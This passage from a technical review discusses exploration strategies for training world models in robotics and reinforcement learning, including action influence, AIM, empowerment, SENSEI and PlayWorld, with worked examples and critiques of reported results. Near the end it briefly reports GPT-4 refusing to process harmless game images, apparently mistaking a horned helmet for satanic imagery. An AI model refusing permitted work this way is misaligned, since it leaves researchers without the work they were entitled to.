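Gates can only select what the latent state already captures, so the agent also has to expose hidden features through its actions. It first practises a range of distinct skills without reward. In a new environment, it favours skills whose results reveal a hidden feature, as lifting a cube reveals its weight. It uses the data to improve its compact state, which it then extends when it meets a new task. To choose which task to explore next, it picks the one with the largest combination of ensemble disagreement and reward prediction error.

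In a simulated stacking task, the researchers could compare the learned state with the true one. The learned state closely matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper, but it missed the sizes of the objects and whether the gripper was open. To pick something up, a robot needs to know whether its gripper is open, so the learned state is not always sufficient for the task.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Performance fell when they replaced the probing skills with random actions, removed the gates, or removed the objective that preserved information about the reward. The gates mattered most on new tasks, where the system's policies often scored about 90% as high as policies that received the true state. The system's policies also did well at pushing a coffee cup, although neither the cup nor pushing had appeared in training. These tests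 show that the exploration and the compact state both contribute, but they don't measure how much each improves the other. On new tasks, a broader form of curiosity sometimes beat the skills learned without the extra search for hidden features, which suggests that wide coverage helps when tasks change.

### When relevance is misjudged

An agent that judges relevance with a poor model can overlook something important. Suppose a delivery robot's first model wrongly treats a rug as impassable. The best controller for that model goes round the rug, so an error in the rug's friction appears to have no effect on performance, and the robot never tests it. Wagenmaker and colleagues' 2023 method adds a little uniform exploration to guard against such mistakes. They prove that the remaining error in H then matters less and less as the agent collects data, but the guarantee holds only after it has collected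 a certain amount.

Data can also be too narrow even for a single known task. In one experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained models mainly on transitions close to an expert's path, which raised the reward when there was little training data. But performance fell when the transitions were too close to the path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model couldn't predict what would happen next.

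A change of task can make a previously adequate model useless. If the left pocket of the table becomes worth 10 points and the right one nothing, the model that always predicts the left pocket will give the push a value of 10, when its true value is still 5. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that fitting a model closely to the data from one task is often tolerable until the environment changes, when it becomes a serious problem.

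A designer who can list the likely tasks can average their weights. Suppose the drone will hover on 90% of its flights and race on the other 10%, and air resistance has a weight of 0.01 when it hovers and 4 when it races. The average weight of air resistance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.409, which raises its best share of 100 measurements from 9 to 39.

| Measurements of thrust / air resistance | Extra cost when hovering | Extra cost when racing | Average |
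|---|---|---|---|
| 91 / 9 (best for hovering) | 0.012 | 0.455 | 0.056 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 61 / 39 (best on average) | 0.017 | 0.119 | 0.027 |

Planning only for hovering doubles the average extra cost compared with an even split, because the controller performs so much worse in the rare races. The even split is within 5% of the best one, so the designer would gain little here from knowing the exact probabilities. Knowing the tasks would help much more if the model also had dozens of parameters that affected neither hovering nor racing.

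## Data that show what actions change

A designer who can't list the likely tasks still knows how the agent will use its model. A planner compares actions, so it needs a model whose predictions change correctly when the action changes. *Action influence* measures how much a set of data can reveal about this. It is the mutual information between the action taken and the next state, given the current state:

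I(A; S′ | S) = H[S′ | S] − H[S′ | S, A]

The first term is the entropy of the next state given the current state, and the second is its entropy given both the current state and the action.

Suppose a robot has two actions, and each always leads to a different next state. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the next state, so the second term is zero. An expert who picks the first action 99% of the time produces data with an action influence of H(0.99) = 0.081 bits per step. An agent that picks each action half the time produces 1 bit per step. If each action led to its usual state only 90% of the time and to the other state otherwise, the figures would fall to 0.025 bits for the expert and 0.531 bits for the agent.

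### Influence, uncertainty and relevance

The formula for action influence resembles the outcome form of the expected information gain (EIG), but it compares what different actions do in the actual environment, whereas EIG compares what different hypotheses predict for one action. Action influence doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it doesn't fall as the agent learns.

Suppose that, in the room with three devices, the panel stays blank and the light stays off unless the agent presses them, and the agent chooses evenly between the two options for each device.

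| Choice | EIG of the first try | EIG of the second try | Action influence | Value of the first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: one position or the other | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Panel: press or leave alone | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Light: press or leave alone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 0 |

The panel has as much action influence as the switch, although only the switch matters for the task. Even the light has some, because pressing its button makes it more likely to come on. An agent that only maximised action influence could keep flipping the switch indefinitely after it had learned the wiring.

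An agent's influence also varies from state to state. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a robot arm that can move an object only once the two are in contact. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to detect states in which the agent has influence. A neural network predicts the next state for several sampled actions, and the score is the average divergence of these predictions from their mean. On robotic manipulation tasks, agents that used the score to guide exploration and learning needed much less data.

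### How a model learns to ignore actions

Training on the expert's data does little to make a model use the action in its predictions. In the example with two actions, a model that always gave 99% probability to the first state, whatever the robot did, would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.081 bits per step, compared with zero for a perfect model. But if a planner used that model to predict the result of the second action, it would give 99% probability to the wrong state. On evenly mixed data, a model that ignored the action would have an average loss of at least one bit per step.

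*AnyGoal* (2026) describes the same failure in general terms. If the data come from a policy π, a model can fit them well by learning

T_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

where T is the true transition function and the sum runs over actions. This is a prediction of what the demonstrator usually causes to happen, and it leaves out the action that the planner supplied.

Video models can show a robot succeeding when it should fail. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction specifies that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean, realistic lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real robot failed to grasp a piece of fruit, but a model given the same first image and the robot's recorded actions showed a successful grasp. A planner that relied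 on such a model would rate almost any plan as successful.

Hansen and Wang test whether a model uses actions by comparing its error when given the correct actions to its error when given actions shuffled between recordings. If shuffling makes little difference, the model is ignoring the actions.

More expert data can help, because most experts occasionally deviate from their usual moves. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on expert data from Four Rooms, a small simulated grid in which an agent can move forward or turn. The model trained on 150 episodes mostly predicted the expert's usual move, regardless of the command. The model trained on 300,000 episodes responded almost perfectly to each command. Robots can rarely collect that many episodes, so the researchers looked for a way to get the same information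 from fewer.

### A limit set by the data

Bateman and colleagues score a model by how much the action improves its predictions:

score = error without the action − error with the action

Each error is the average divergence between the true and predicted distributions of next states. For the first error, the model averages its predictions over the actions the policy might have taken. A model that ignores the action scores zero.

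They prove that this score can't exceed the action influence. In the example with two actions, even a perfect model scores only 0.081 bits on the expert's data. On evenly mixed data, a perfect model scores 1 bit, and a model that gives 90% probability to the correct next state scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. The shortfall, 0.152 bits here, measures how badly the model would infer the action from the two states. It can't be negative because it is a divergence between two distributions.

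The paper's abstract describes this as a limit on what "any model trained on that data can express", which is stronger than the theorem. The theorem compares the score with the influence for the same states and policy, so it doesn't limit how well a model trained on one policy's data can do on another's. For instance, 100,000 steps from the expert contain about 1,000 uses of the second action. A model could learn the effects of both actions from these steps and then score close to 1 bit on evenly mixed data. The Four Rooms model trained on 300,000 episodes did learn to respond to actions from expert data. Low action influence therefore slows learning, but learning is impossible without outside knowledge only when the expert never tries the alternatives.

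A high limit doesn't guarantee a high score. Evenly mixed data allow up to 1 bit per step, but a model may still fail to learn from them because there are too few examples or it can't represent the dynamics.

### The reward and the collection loop

Action Influence Maximization (AIM) is a method for collecting data that raise this limit. Its reward for a transition has two parts:

r = [ log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) ] + [ log ρ(s) − log d(s) ]

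β is how common the action is in the existing data for that state, and q is how probable the action looks once the next state is also known. The first part is large when the action is rare and the next state reveals which action was taken. In the second part, d is how common the state is in the data, and ρ is how common it should be, given the situations in which people will use the model. Without a particular use in mind, Bateman and colleagues treat all target states as equally important, so this part favours states that are rare in the data.

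In the two-action example, the next state always identifies the action, so q is 1. The first part of the reward is then 0.01 bits for the expert's usual action and 6.64 bits for the other. If the second part is the same for both, the ideal update multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its reward. This gives 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1 and 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1, so the new policy chooses the two actions equally often. If both actions had the same effect, the next state would give no information about which one the robot took, and the reward for both would be zero, however rare one of them was.

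The method alternates between scoring old data and collecting new data:

1. Train networks on all the recorded transitions to estimate q, β and d.
2. Calculate the reward for every recorded transition, after rescaling its two parts so that neither dominates.
3. Train a policy to earn high rewards while staying close to the recorded behaviour.
4. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and add them to the data.
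5. Return to step 1, and train the world model when collection ends.

AIM chooses data without using the world model, so unlike ensemble disagreement, it doesn't depend on a partly trained model's estimate of its own errors. It does depend on the estimates of q, β and d, which can be poor far from the data. In one test, the estimated reward was high in regions outside the robot's normal workspace. This is one reason for step 3, which makes the robot try variations on the expert's behaviour before it moves further from it.

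The first part of the reward gives no credit for random results unrelated to the action, so it offers some protection against the noisy television. The second part may not, because static produces a different picture at every step, and an estimate of d based on images could count each picture as a rare state. Both of the paper's test environments are deterministic, so the experiments don't settle this.

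### Results with a simulated robot arm

The main test used Push-T, in which a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Bateman and colleagues began with about 3,000 episodes from an expert policy and collected 500 more with AIM in five rounds. They then trained a video world model on all the data. To test how accurately it showed the tip of the arm (the end-effector), they measured *recall*, the share of the tip's pixels that the model predicts to within 10% of the colour range.

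The model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes when it predicted ten steps of a weak policy trained to imitate the expert. The paper bases its claim of an 85-fold reduction in data on this result. In a second test, where a policy pushed the block away from the target, the model approached but did not match one trained on 19,000 expert episodes.

Accuracy for the arm stayed flat or fell as the researchers added data from other exploration methods. These were the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards prediction error, and three skill-discovery methods (DIAYN, DADS and METRA), which encourage an agent to learn behaviours with distinct results.

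The next table comes from a harder version of the test, with sharper images and 33-step predictions. "Both" is the average of the lower of the two recalls at each step. The recovery data come from a policy that alternates between random movement and expert behaviour.

| Training data | Arm tip, imitation test | Block, imitation test | Both, imitation test | Both, push-away test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
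| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.344 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.215 | 0.169 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 ICM | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 DIAYN | 0.233 | 0.364 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.266 | 0.226 |

On the imitation test, AIM's data helped far more than any other addition. Most of the gain was in the arm, where recall rose by 82%, compared with 25% for the block. The arm responds to every action, while the block moves only on contact, so an agent rewarded for distinguishable results can earn a lot by varying the arm's movements. Unlike task-optimal exploration, AIM doesn't weight errors by how much they hurt performance on a task, so its reward gives the block no extra weight.

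Other data did better on other measures. On the imitation test, adding ICM data improved the model's predictions of the block almost as much as adding AIM data. On the push-away test, it improved them more (0.242 compared with 0.201). Training on 3,000 recovery episodes alone gave a better model than training on the expert and AIM data combined, both on the push-away test and on a third test that mixed the imitating policy with the one that pushed the block away. A designer who expects varied behaviour might therefore gain more from choosing a better source for the first 3,000 episodes than from adding 500 special ones.

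### Does the influence term explain the gain?

Bateman and colleagues also removed parts of AIM one at a time. Removing the influence term, which left only the reward for rare states, did not change joint recall on the imitation test (0.344) but raised it from 0.165 to 0.192 on the push-away test. Without the reward for rare states, joint recall on the imitation test was 0.340. Keeping the first reward for all 500 episodes, instead of updating it each round, raised joint recall on that test to 0.379.

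The influence term and the reward for rare states may be interchangeable because both favour what is missing from the data. Alternatively, much of the gain may come from how AIM trains its policy, which keeps the robot near the expert's behaviour while varying it. A version with neither term would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The best evidence for the influence term comes from 20 people who judged which of two predicted videos better matched the robot's real behaviour. On the imitation test, they preferred the version with only the influence term to the one with only the reward for rare states, but the margins of error overlap.

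The comparison with curiosity (ICM) and skill discovery (DIAYN) has a similar weakness, because the methods differed in more than their rewards. ICM and DIAYN used a different learning algorithm and read object positions directly from the simulator. The researchers also defined both methods' rewards using only the block's position, so it isn't surprising that the resulting data did little to improve predictions of the arm.

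The baselines did not include ensemble disagreement. ICM is a poor substitute, because it rewards surprise only after it has occurred. The results therefore don't show that AIM is better than Plan2Explore or the uncertainty-driven collection that Hansen and Wang tested. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so the stated margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

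In Four Rooms, the best data came from random actions that began in random places. With four rounds of 100 episodes, AIM came close to this result. Without random starting places, which a real robot rarely has, random actions were much less effective because the agent seldom left the first room. AIM's agent went farther from its starting place and visited largely different areas in each round.

Four Rooms also provides the main evidence that the score tracks accuracy. Across 36 models trained on different kinds and amounts of data, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.979. Some of this correlation is expected because larger datasets improve both. Also, in a deterministic grid where actions determine what happens next, a model can hardly predict well without responding to them. The correlation could be weaker where much of the scene changes by itself.

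### Empowerment

AIM's objective is closely related to *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can control its future. The one-step version is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

where p(a) is any way of choosing between the actions. Engineers call such a maximum the *capacity* of a channel. In this case the agent sends a message by acting, and an observer reads it from the next state. For the two reliable actions, the empowerment is 1 bit even if the agent picks one of them 99% of the time.

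When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the middle of a room, a robot that can step in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so it can reach only three states and has 1.58 bits. On ice that sends it in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. The original definition also covers sequences of several actions (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026). With two steps in open space, the robot can finish in any of nine places, which gives 3.17 bits.

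The maximum describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the choice of actions that achieves the capacity differs from the agent's own policy. Bateman and colleagues call their objective identical to one-step empowerment, and the formulas agree when the states are fixed and the policy can vary. But an agent that uses empowerment as a reward can earn 2 bits per step by standing in the middle of a room. Because it always takes the same action there, the data it collects have no action influence. AIM instead rewards the action that the robot takes.

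### Curiosity and competence in a dangerous room

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested whether empowerment can complement information gain. Their agent started in the corner of a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. The only way out of the corner was a narrow gap between walls and lava. The first version of the agent received its position and direction as input and learned transition probabilities by counting.

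Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and sometimes slid into the lava. The agent that sought only empowerment stayed at the start and never died. An agent that received the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice, so it discovered more states per death than the agent that sought only information gain.

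The second version used the Dreamer world model and learned from images. With empowerment alone, the agent again failed to get through the gap, though it did explore the starting corner. Combining the rewards helped less than before. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained agents in four kinds of grid and tested them on new layouts with ordinary task rewards. Novelty and information gain prepared agents best for predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them best for random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as the better single reward.

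The two rewards in this version don't measure exactly what their names suggest. Finding the maximum in the empowerment formula was too slow, so the researchers assumed random actions and measured the influence of actions under that random policy. The information reward measured how much the latest image changed the model's estimate of its latent state. This rewards surprise, so it can stay high when there is nothing left to learn, which may explain why the Dreamer agent fixated on randomly moving walls.

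### People and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12, and several kinds of trained agent. All played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. The people had up to 20 minutes and were given no goal or score, while the agents trained for a million steps.

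The researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record. *Entropy* measured the variety of states the player visited. *Information gain* rose each time the player tried an action in a given state, but by less with each repetition. *Empowerment* was the one-step measure, estimated from the results the player had seen and added up over states. The researchers compared these quantities with measures of progress, such as the number of game achievements a player had reached.

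In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with progress. In children, entropy and empowerment rose consistently with progress, but information gain was only weakly related to it. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain information by trying many actions in every state, even though most of them do nothing. Children scored about as high as adults on information gain but made less progress, perhaps because they were worse at guessing which actions would work. The adult result for information gain may depend on the analysis, since a preprint with the same title by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported no significant link between information gain and progress in either group.

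Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that variety may be more useful early in exploration and control more useful later. This is plausible, but the study can't show that a desire for control drove the players. The estimate of empowerment treats the results of untried actions as random, so it rises as a player discovers what works. A player who makes progress for any reason will therefore tend to have a higher empowerment estimate.

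The researchers did not directly test empowerment by training an agent to seek it, because calculating it takes too much computing power. Instead, they trained NovelD agents with a reward related to information gain and APT agents with a reward for entropy. Adults outperformed both types of agent, and NovelD did better than APT on four of the five measures of progress, although entropy was more consistently linked with progress in people.

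Although APT was rewarded for visiting varied states, it ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. The researchers measured entropy using a short description of each state, which covered what the player was facing, what it was carrying, and any improvement in its health or supplies. APT's reward came from much more detailed inputs, so the agent could be rewarded for differences that had little to do with what a player can do in the game.

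## Exploring for semantic diversity

APT may have rewarded trivial differences in Crafter. One way to avoid this is to measure *semantic diversity*, which is variety in what happens as a person would describe it, such as different objects used in different ways, rather than in raw pixels or coordinates.

### What counts as a different event

Suppose a robot records 100 clips of its arm waving, each in a new pose. The poses have an entropy of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, the most that 100 clips can have, but a person's descriptions of the clips have 0 bits, because they would all be "the arm waves". If the robot instead lifts, slides, topples and drops a cup 25 times each, the descriptions have 2 bits. The poses may still all differ, in which case a measure of state coverage would give both datasets the same score. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins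 and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated humanoid. Most sequences of actions make it fall, and the many ways of falling probably amount to a single outcome.

The opposite case is a pair of actions that look alike but have different results. A robot that slowly pushes a tall, uniform box will slide it or topple it, depending on the height of the push. The box topples above the height

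width / (2 × friction coefficient)

A box 4 cm wide with a friction coefficient of 0.5 slides if pushed below a height of 4 cm and tips over if pushed above it. Pushes at 3.9 and 4.1 cm therefore have different results, even though they are almost identical in pixels and coordinates. A description of each push must include the result, since "the robot pushes the box" fits both.

Semantic diversity also differs from epistemic uncertainty:

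| Experience | Change in pixels or coordinates | Epistemic uncertainty | New description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm waves in a new pose | Large | Low once the model can predict the arm | No |
| A slightly higher push topples the box for the first time | Small until the box falls | High if the tipping height is unknown | Yes |
| A television shows new static | Large | Low once the model has learned that it is noise | No |
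| The box slides on an unfamiliar surface | Small | High if the friction is unknown | Probably not |

The right level of detail in an agent's descriptions depends on the task. In the room with a hundred panels, a switch and a light, an agent that maximises expected information gain presses every panel before it tries the switch. An agent that wants one example of each kind of event needs only three tries, provided its descriptions treat all the panels alike. If the descriptions mention each panel's pattern, this agent could also spend most of its time on panels.

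### Variety in batches and groups of explorers

Diversity was useful in active learning long before anyone measured it by meaning. A learner that requests many labels at once can waste most of them if it picks only the highest-scoring inputs, because those inputs may be nearly identical.

The *core-set* method, which Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese presented in 2018, avoids this by ignoring uncertainty. It chooses inputs so that every input in the pool is close to a chosen one, measuring distance between the features that a neural network computes. A simple version repeatedly picks the input furthest from all those chosen so far.

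BatchBALD, which Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal presented in 2019, still uses information gain but calculates it for the whole batch. For example, the photograph that divided ten cat classifiers evenly has a BALD score of 0.92 bits, so adding the scores of two near-identical copies gives 1.84 bits. Their joint information gain is only 0.98 bits, because the first label nearly shows which classifiers are right. BatchBALD would replace the second copy with any unrelated photograph worth more than 0.06 bits.

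The same problem arises when several agents explore at once. If two robots each head for the most informative place, and a visit there yields 3 bits, they may both return with the same 3 bits. Sending one of them to a different place worth 2 bits would bring the total to 5. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, present a method called CASCADE for this situation. It trains a group of explorers inside a world model, each with the reward

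λ × (distance from the other explorers) + (1 − λ) × (ensemble disagreement)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The distance compares the latent state in which an explorer's imagined trajectory ends with the end states of the explorers before it in the order.

All the explorers then collect a large batch of data before being retrained. In a maze of connected rooms, CASCADE reached the goal almost twice as often as a group of Plan2Explore agents trained independently. In Crafter, its explorers unlocked 16 of 22 skills, the most of any method tested. When controlling a simulated walking figure, CASCADE's explorers behaved in a variety of ways, while the independent agents all behaved much alike. Policies trained on CASCADE's data were still far from optimal on the figure's tasks.

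These results support seeking variety as well as information gain. But CASCADE measures variety by distance in the model's latent state, and that distance may be large even between two poses of a waving arm. Core-sets have the same weakness if the network's features don't separate events by meaning.

### Taking descriptions from language

People use language to group situations by what matters to them. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out that a person would probably caption any screen of static as "a TV with no signal". An agent that looked for new captions would therefore soon leave the television.

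Tam and colleagues rewarded agents in a simulated house for reaching scenes whose captions a network predicted poorly. To test whether the captions' meaning mattered, or only that they sort many images into fewer groups, they trained other agents with shuffled captions. Each caption appeared about as often as before, but the images that shared it had only superficial visual features in common. These agents learned to lift objects faster than agents that sought visual novelty, but they failed at harder tasks, such as putting an object on a bed or finding a toy in another room. Agents with the real captions did better, so the way language groups scenes contributed to their performance.

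An agent can benefit without written captions. Tam and colleagues also measured novelty with image features from networks trained to match photographs to captions. In a simulated city, these features doubled the area agents visited, and using captions directly tripled it at best. In the house, such features reduced the experience needed by 50–70% for lifting and placing objects and by 18–38% for finding them.

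Du and colleagues use a language model to suggest what to try. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's surroundings and possible actions in words.
2. A language model suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree.
3. The agent acts, and the program describes what happened.
4. If the description is close enough in meaning to a suggested goal, the agent receives a reward, but only once per episode for each goal.

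In a modified version of Crafter, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that sought only novelty and about nine for agents rewarded for the game's true achievements. Du and colleagues had added many pointless actions to the game, such as trying to eat a zombie, and the language model could use common sense to rule many of them out. ELLM's advantage might be smaller where most actions are sensible.

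OMNI (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose tasks that are learnable and that people would find interesting. In *SENSEI* (2025), Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such methods often assume things real robots lack, such as a program that describes every event in words or a ready-made set of high-level actions. Their method works from images and low-level actions.

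### SENSEI

SENSEI combines a learned measure of what is interesting with ensemble disagreement. It has two preparatory steps:

1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore and saves the images it sees.
2. A *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input, compares pairs of these images. For each pair it answers which is more interesting, or that both are, or that it can't tell. A small network then learns a score R that reproduces these judgements.

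In the usual form of this technique, the score gives the probability that image A is more interesting than image B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

so an image with a score of 2 beats one with a score of 0 about 88% of the time. In the experiments, GPT-4 made the comparisons.

The agent then explores again and trains a new world model to predict the interest score as well as the next latent state. This lets the agent estimate how interesting an imagined situation would be without generating an image or querying GPT-4.

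The exploration reward depends on where the agent is. When the predicted interest score is low, the agent mainly tries to reach something more interesting. Once the score passes a threshold, it mainly looks for actions whose results the models in the ensemble predict differently. In the main robot experiment, the threshold was the 75th percentile of recent scores. This disagreement had no weight below the threshold and ten times the weight of interest above it. A robot might therefore first move its gripper to the drawer and then try different ways of pulling the handle.

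Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two settings. Robodesk simulates an arm and a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. MiniHack is a dungeon game, and in the two tasks they used, the agent must fetch a key and then unlock a room or a chest.

Over a million steps of exploration in Robodesk, with three runs per method, SENSEI interacted with most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore or random network distillation (RND) did. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm into different positions, and RND mostly moved it around the middle of the desk and hit the buttons there. In MiniHack, with ten runs per method, SENSEI picked up keys, opened locks and finished the tasks more often than Plan2Explore. Neither method received a reward for doing so.

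The researchers then used the MiniHack world models to train agents with ordinary task rewards. Agents that started with SENSEI's model learned both tasks faster than agents that started with Plan2Explore's model or with none. In the locked-room task, a standard method without a world model took over 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a hundredfold. That figure can't include the 500,000 steps of exploration beforehand or the 500,000 that supplied images for GPT-4. Counting those steps would bring the advantage closer to twentyfold.

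Those extra images also complicate the comparison with Plan2Explore, which explored for half as long in total. SENSEI also takes about a third more computing time per step than Plan2Explore. Labelling was fairly cheap. At the prices the researchers report, judging 200,000 pairs of Robodesk images from two camera angles cost about $1,200.

**Disagreement is still necessary.** When the researchers removed it and left only the interest score, the agent often picked up the key in the locked-room task but didn't explore enough to find the door. In the other task, it carried the key to the chest and stayed there. Standing beside the chest with the key earns a high score at every step, but opening the chest ends the episode. If each step earned 1 point, an agent that opened the chest at step 100 of an 800-step episode would give up 700 points. In Robodesk, the agent without disagreement kept to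 the drawer, the buttons and one nearby block.

Adding the rewards for semantic interest and uncertainty with fixed weights never worked better than switching between them, and when interest had too much weight, the robot again kept returning to the same few objects. SENSEI uses semantic interest to direct uncertainty-seeking towards useful places, but its results don't show that interest can replace uncertainty-seeking.

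### PlayWorld

*PlayWorld* uses language to vary what a real robot does. The goal was a video world model that could predict failures as well as successes. Such a model is hard to learn from demonstrations because they contain few failures.

The system collects data in a loop:

1. A vision-language model looks at the table and suggests a short task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl.
2. It often varies the wording, for example by asking the robot to slide the carrot near "the beige container".
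3. A policy trained to follow written instructions attempts the task.
4. If an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the next instruction is to move it back.

The policy follows ordinary instructions well but behaves much less predictably when the wording is unfamiliar. The designers use this weakness to collect more varied data, since a clumsy attempt may produce a slip or collision that the model needs in its training data. Limits on the robot's joints and workspace allow it to run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

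The designers decided against rewarding the robot for the model's uncertainty because of the unstable reward, frequent retraining and safety problems described earlier. Varying the instructions requires no reward and keeps the robot close to movements its policy would naturally make, which are the ones the world model will later have to predict.

The paper compares its method's data only with data from people operating the robot, either demonstrating tasks or playing freely with the objects, so the results can't show whether varied instructions are better than ensemble disagreement or AIM. It says the designers found uncertainty-seeking hard to make reliable, but reports no results from such a system. It also suggests prioritising uncertain interactions in future work, because its own method collects many redundant trajectories.

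The comparison with human data is more informative. The researchers collected 30 hours of robot play with a bowl and toys, blocks, and a towel. They trained video models on different datasets and tested them on 533 clips of successes and failures. The table gives LPIPS, which measures how different the predicted and real images look, so lower is better.

| Type of event | Demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
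|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Compared with six hours of demonstrations, six hours of robot play reduced the error by only 2% on successes but by 8–18% on the other events. Results on three other measures of image quality were mostly similar. Robot play had an advantage in this test because 122 of the clips came from the same family of policies that collected the play data.

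The researchers also used the model to predict how often 18 policies would succeed on the real robot. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true success rates, higher than for the models trained on human data. They then fine-tuned policies entirely inside the world model, which raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65%. Fine-tuning in a model trained on demonstrations helped less and eventually became harmful, because the policy learned to exploit cases where the model showed failures as successes. Some of PlayWorld's advantage may come from having more data, since its full dataset was five times as large as either human dataset.

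### What a description leaves out

A person might use the same words for a box sliding on wood and on rubber, so an agent that looks only for new descriptions would have no reason to learn about friction. Suppose the robot knows that its box topples when pushed above some height between 2 and 6 cm, with every height equally likely. A push at 2 cm slides the box and a push at 6 cm topples it, which covers both descriptions but provides no information about the tipping height. A push at 4 cm repeats one of the descriptions but provides 1 bit of information. Five pushes, each in the middle of the remaining range, would narrow the height to about 1 mm.

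Du and colleagues expect ELLM to help less in tasks where common sense is irrelevant or language can't express what matters, such as fine manipulation.

SENSEI partly addresses this problem, because disagreement could lead the robot to keep testing the box after both descriptions are familiar. But in Robodesk, disagreement counts only in situations that already have a high interest score. GPT-4 also judged single images, which can't show how quickly a box slows down, and Sancaktar and colleagues suggest using videos instead. Their experiments didn't vary friction, so they don't show whether a robot using both interest scores and disagreement would learn about it.

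PlayWorld provides some indirect evidence that a robot can learn about contact without trying to. The robot's instructions didn't mention friction, yet its model predicted slides and slips better than models trained on the same amount of human data. A robot that attempts many different tasks will cause slides and slips by accident. This may be enough to predict how common objects behave, but an agent that needs a precise tipping height would probably have to look for it.

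### Blind spots in the judge

A language model can also fail to suggest an essential goal. In Crafter, ELLM's model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never received a reward for making one. About a third of the goals the model suggested made no sense in general or didn't suit the situation.

Du and colleagues found further evidence in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room. The language model recognised 86–88% of the correct places for objects in two scenes, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. During exploration, the agents put away many more objects in the two scenes where the model was more accurate. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, telling the model what the agent has already achieved, or giving it more knowledge of the environment.

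GPT-4 also had trouble with some pictures in SENSEI's tests. It sometimes confused the dungeon's entrance with its exit, and it sometimes refused to process pictures of the player's character. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that it took the horns on the character's helmet for satanic imagery. They changed both pictures before running the experiments. When they replaced GPT-4 in Robodesk with a handwritten rule for spotting interesting situations, the robot interacted with objects more often, so errors in GPT-4's judgements had reduced those interactions.

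It is harder to tell how much of SENSEI's success comes from GPT-4's own judgement of what is interesting. The main Robodesk prompt told it to favour images in which the robot held or moved something, and the MiniHack prompt stressed finding items and new rooms. In another test, GPT-4 wrote its own description of the Robodesk scene, and the robot interacted with objects about as often as with the main prompt. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that this step can be fully automated. However, they had used the handwritten rule to select the image pairs, so that each set included clear contrasts between interesting and dull behaviour. They think a larger random set would also work, but didn't test one.

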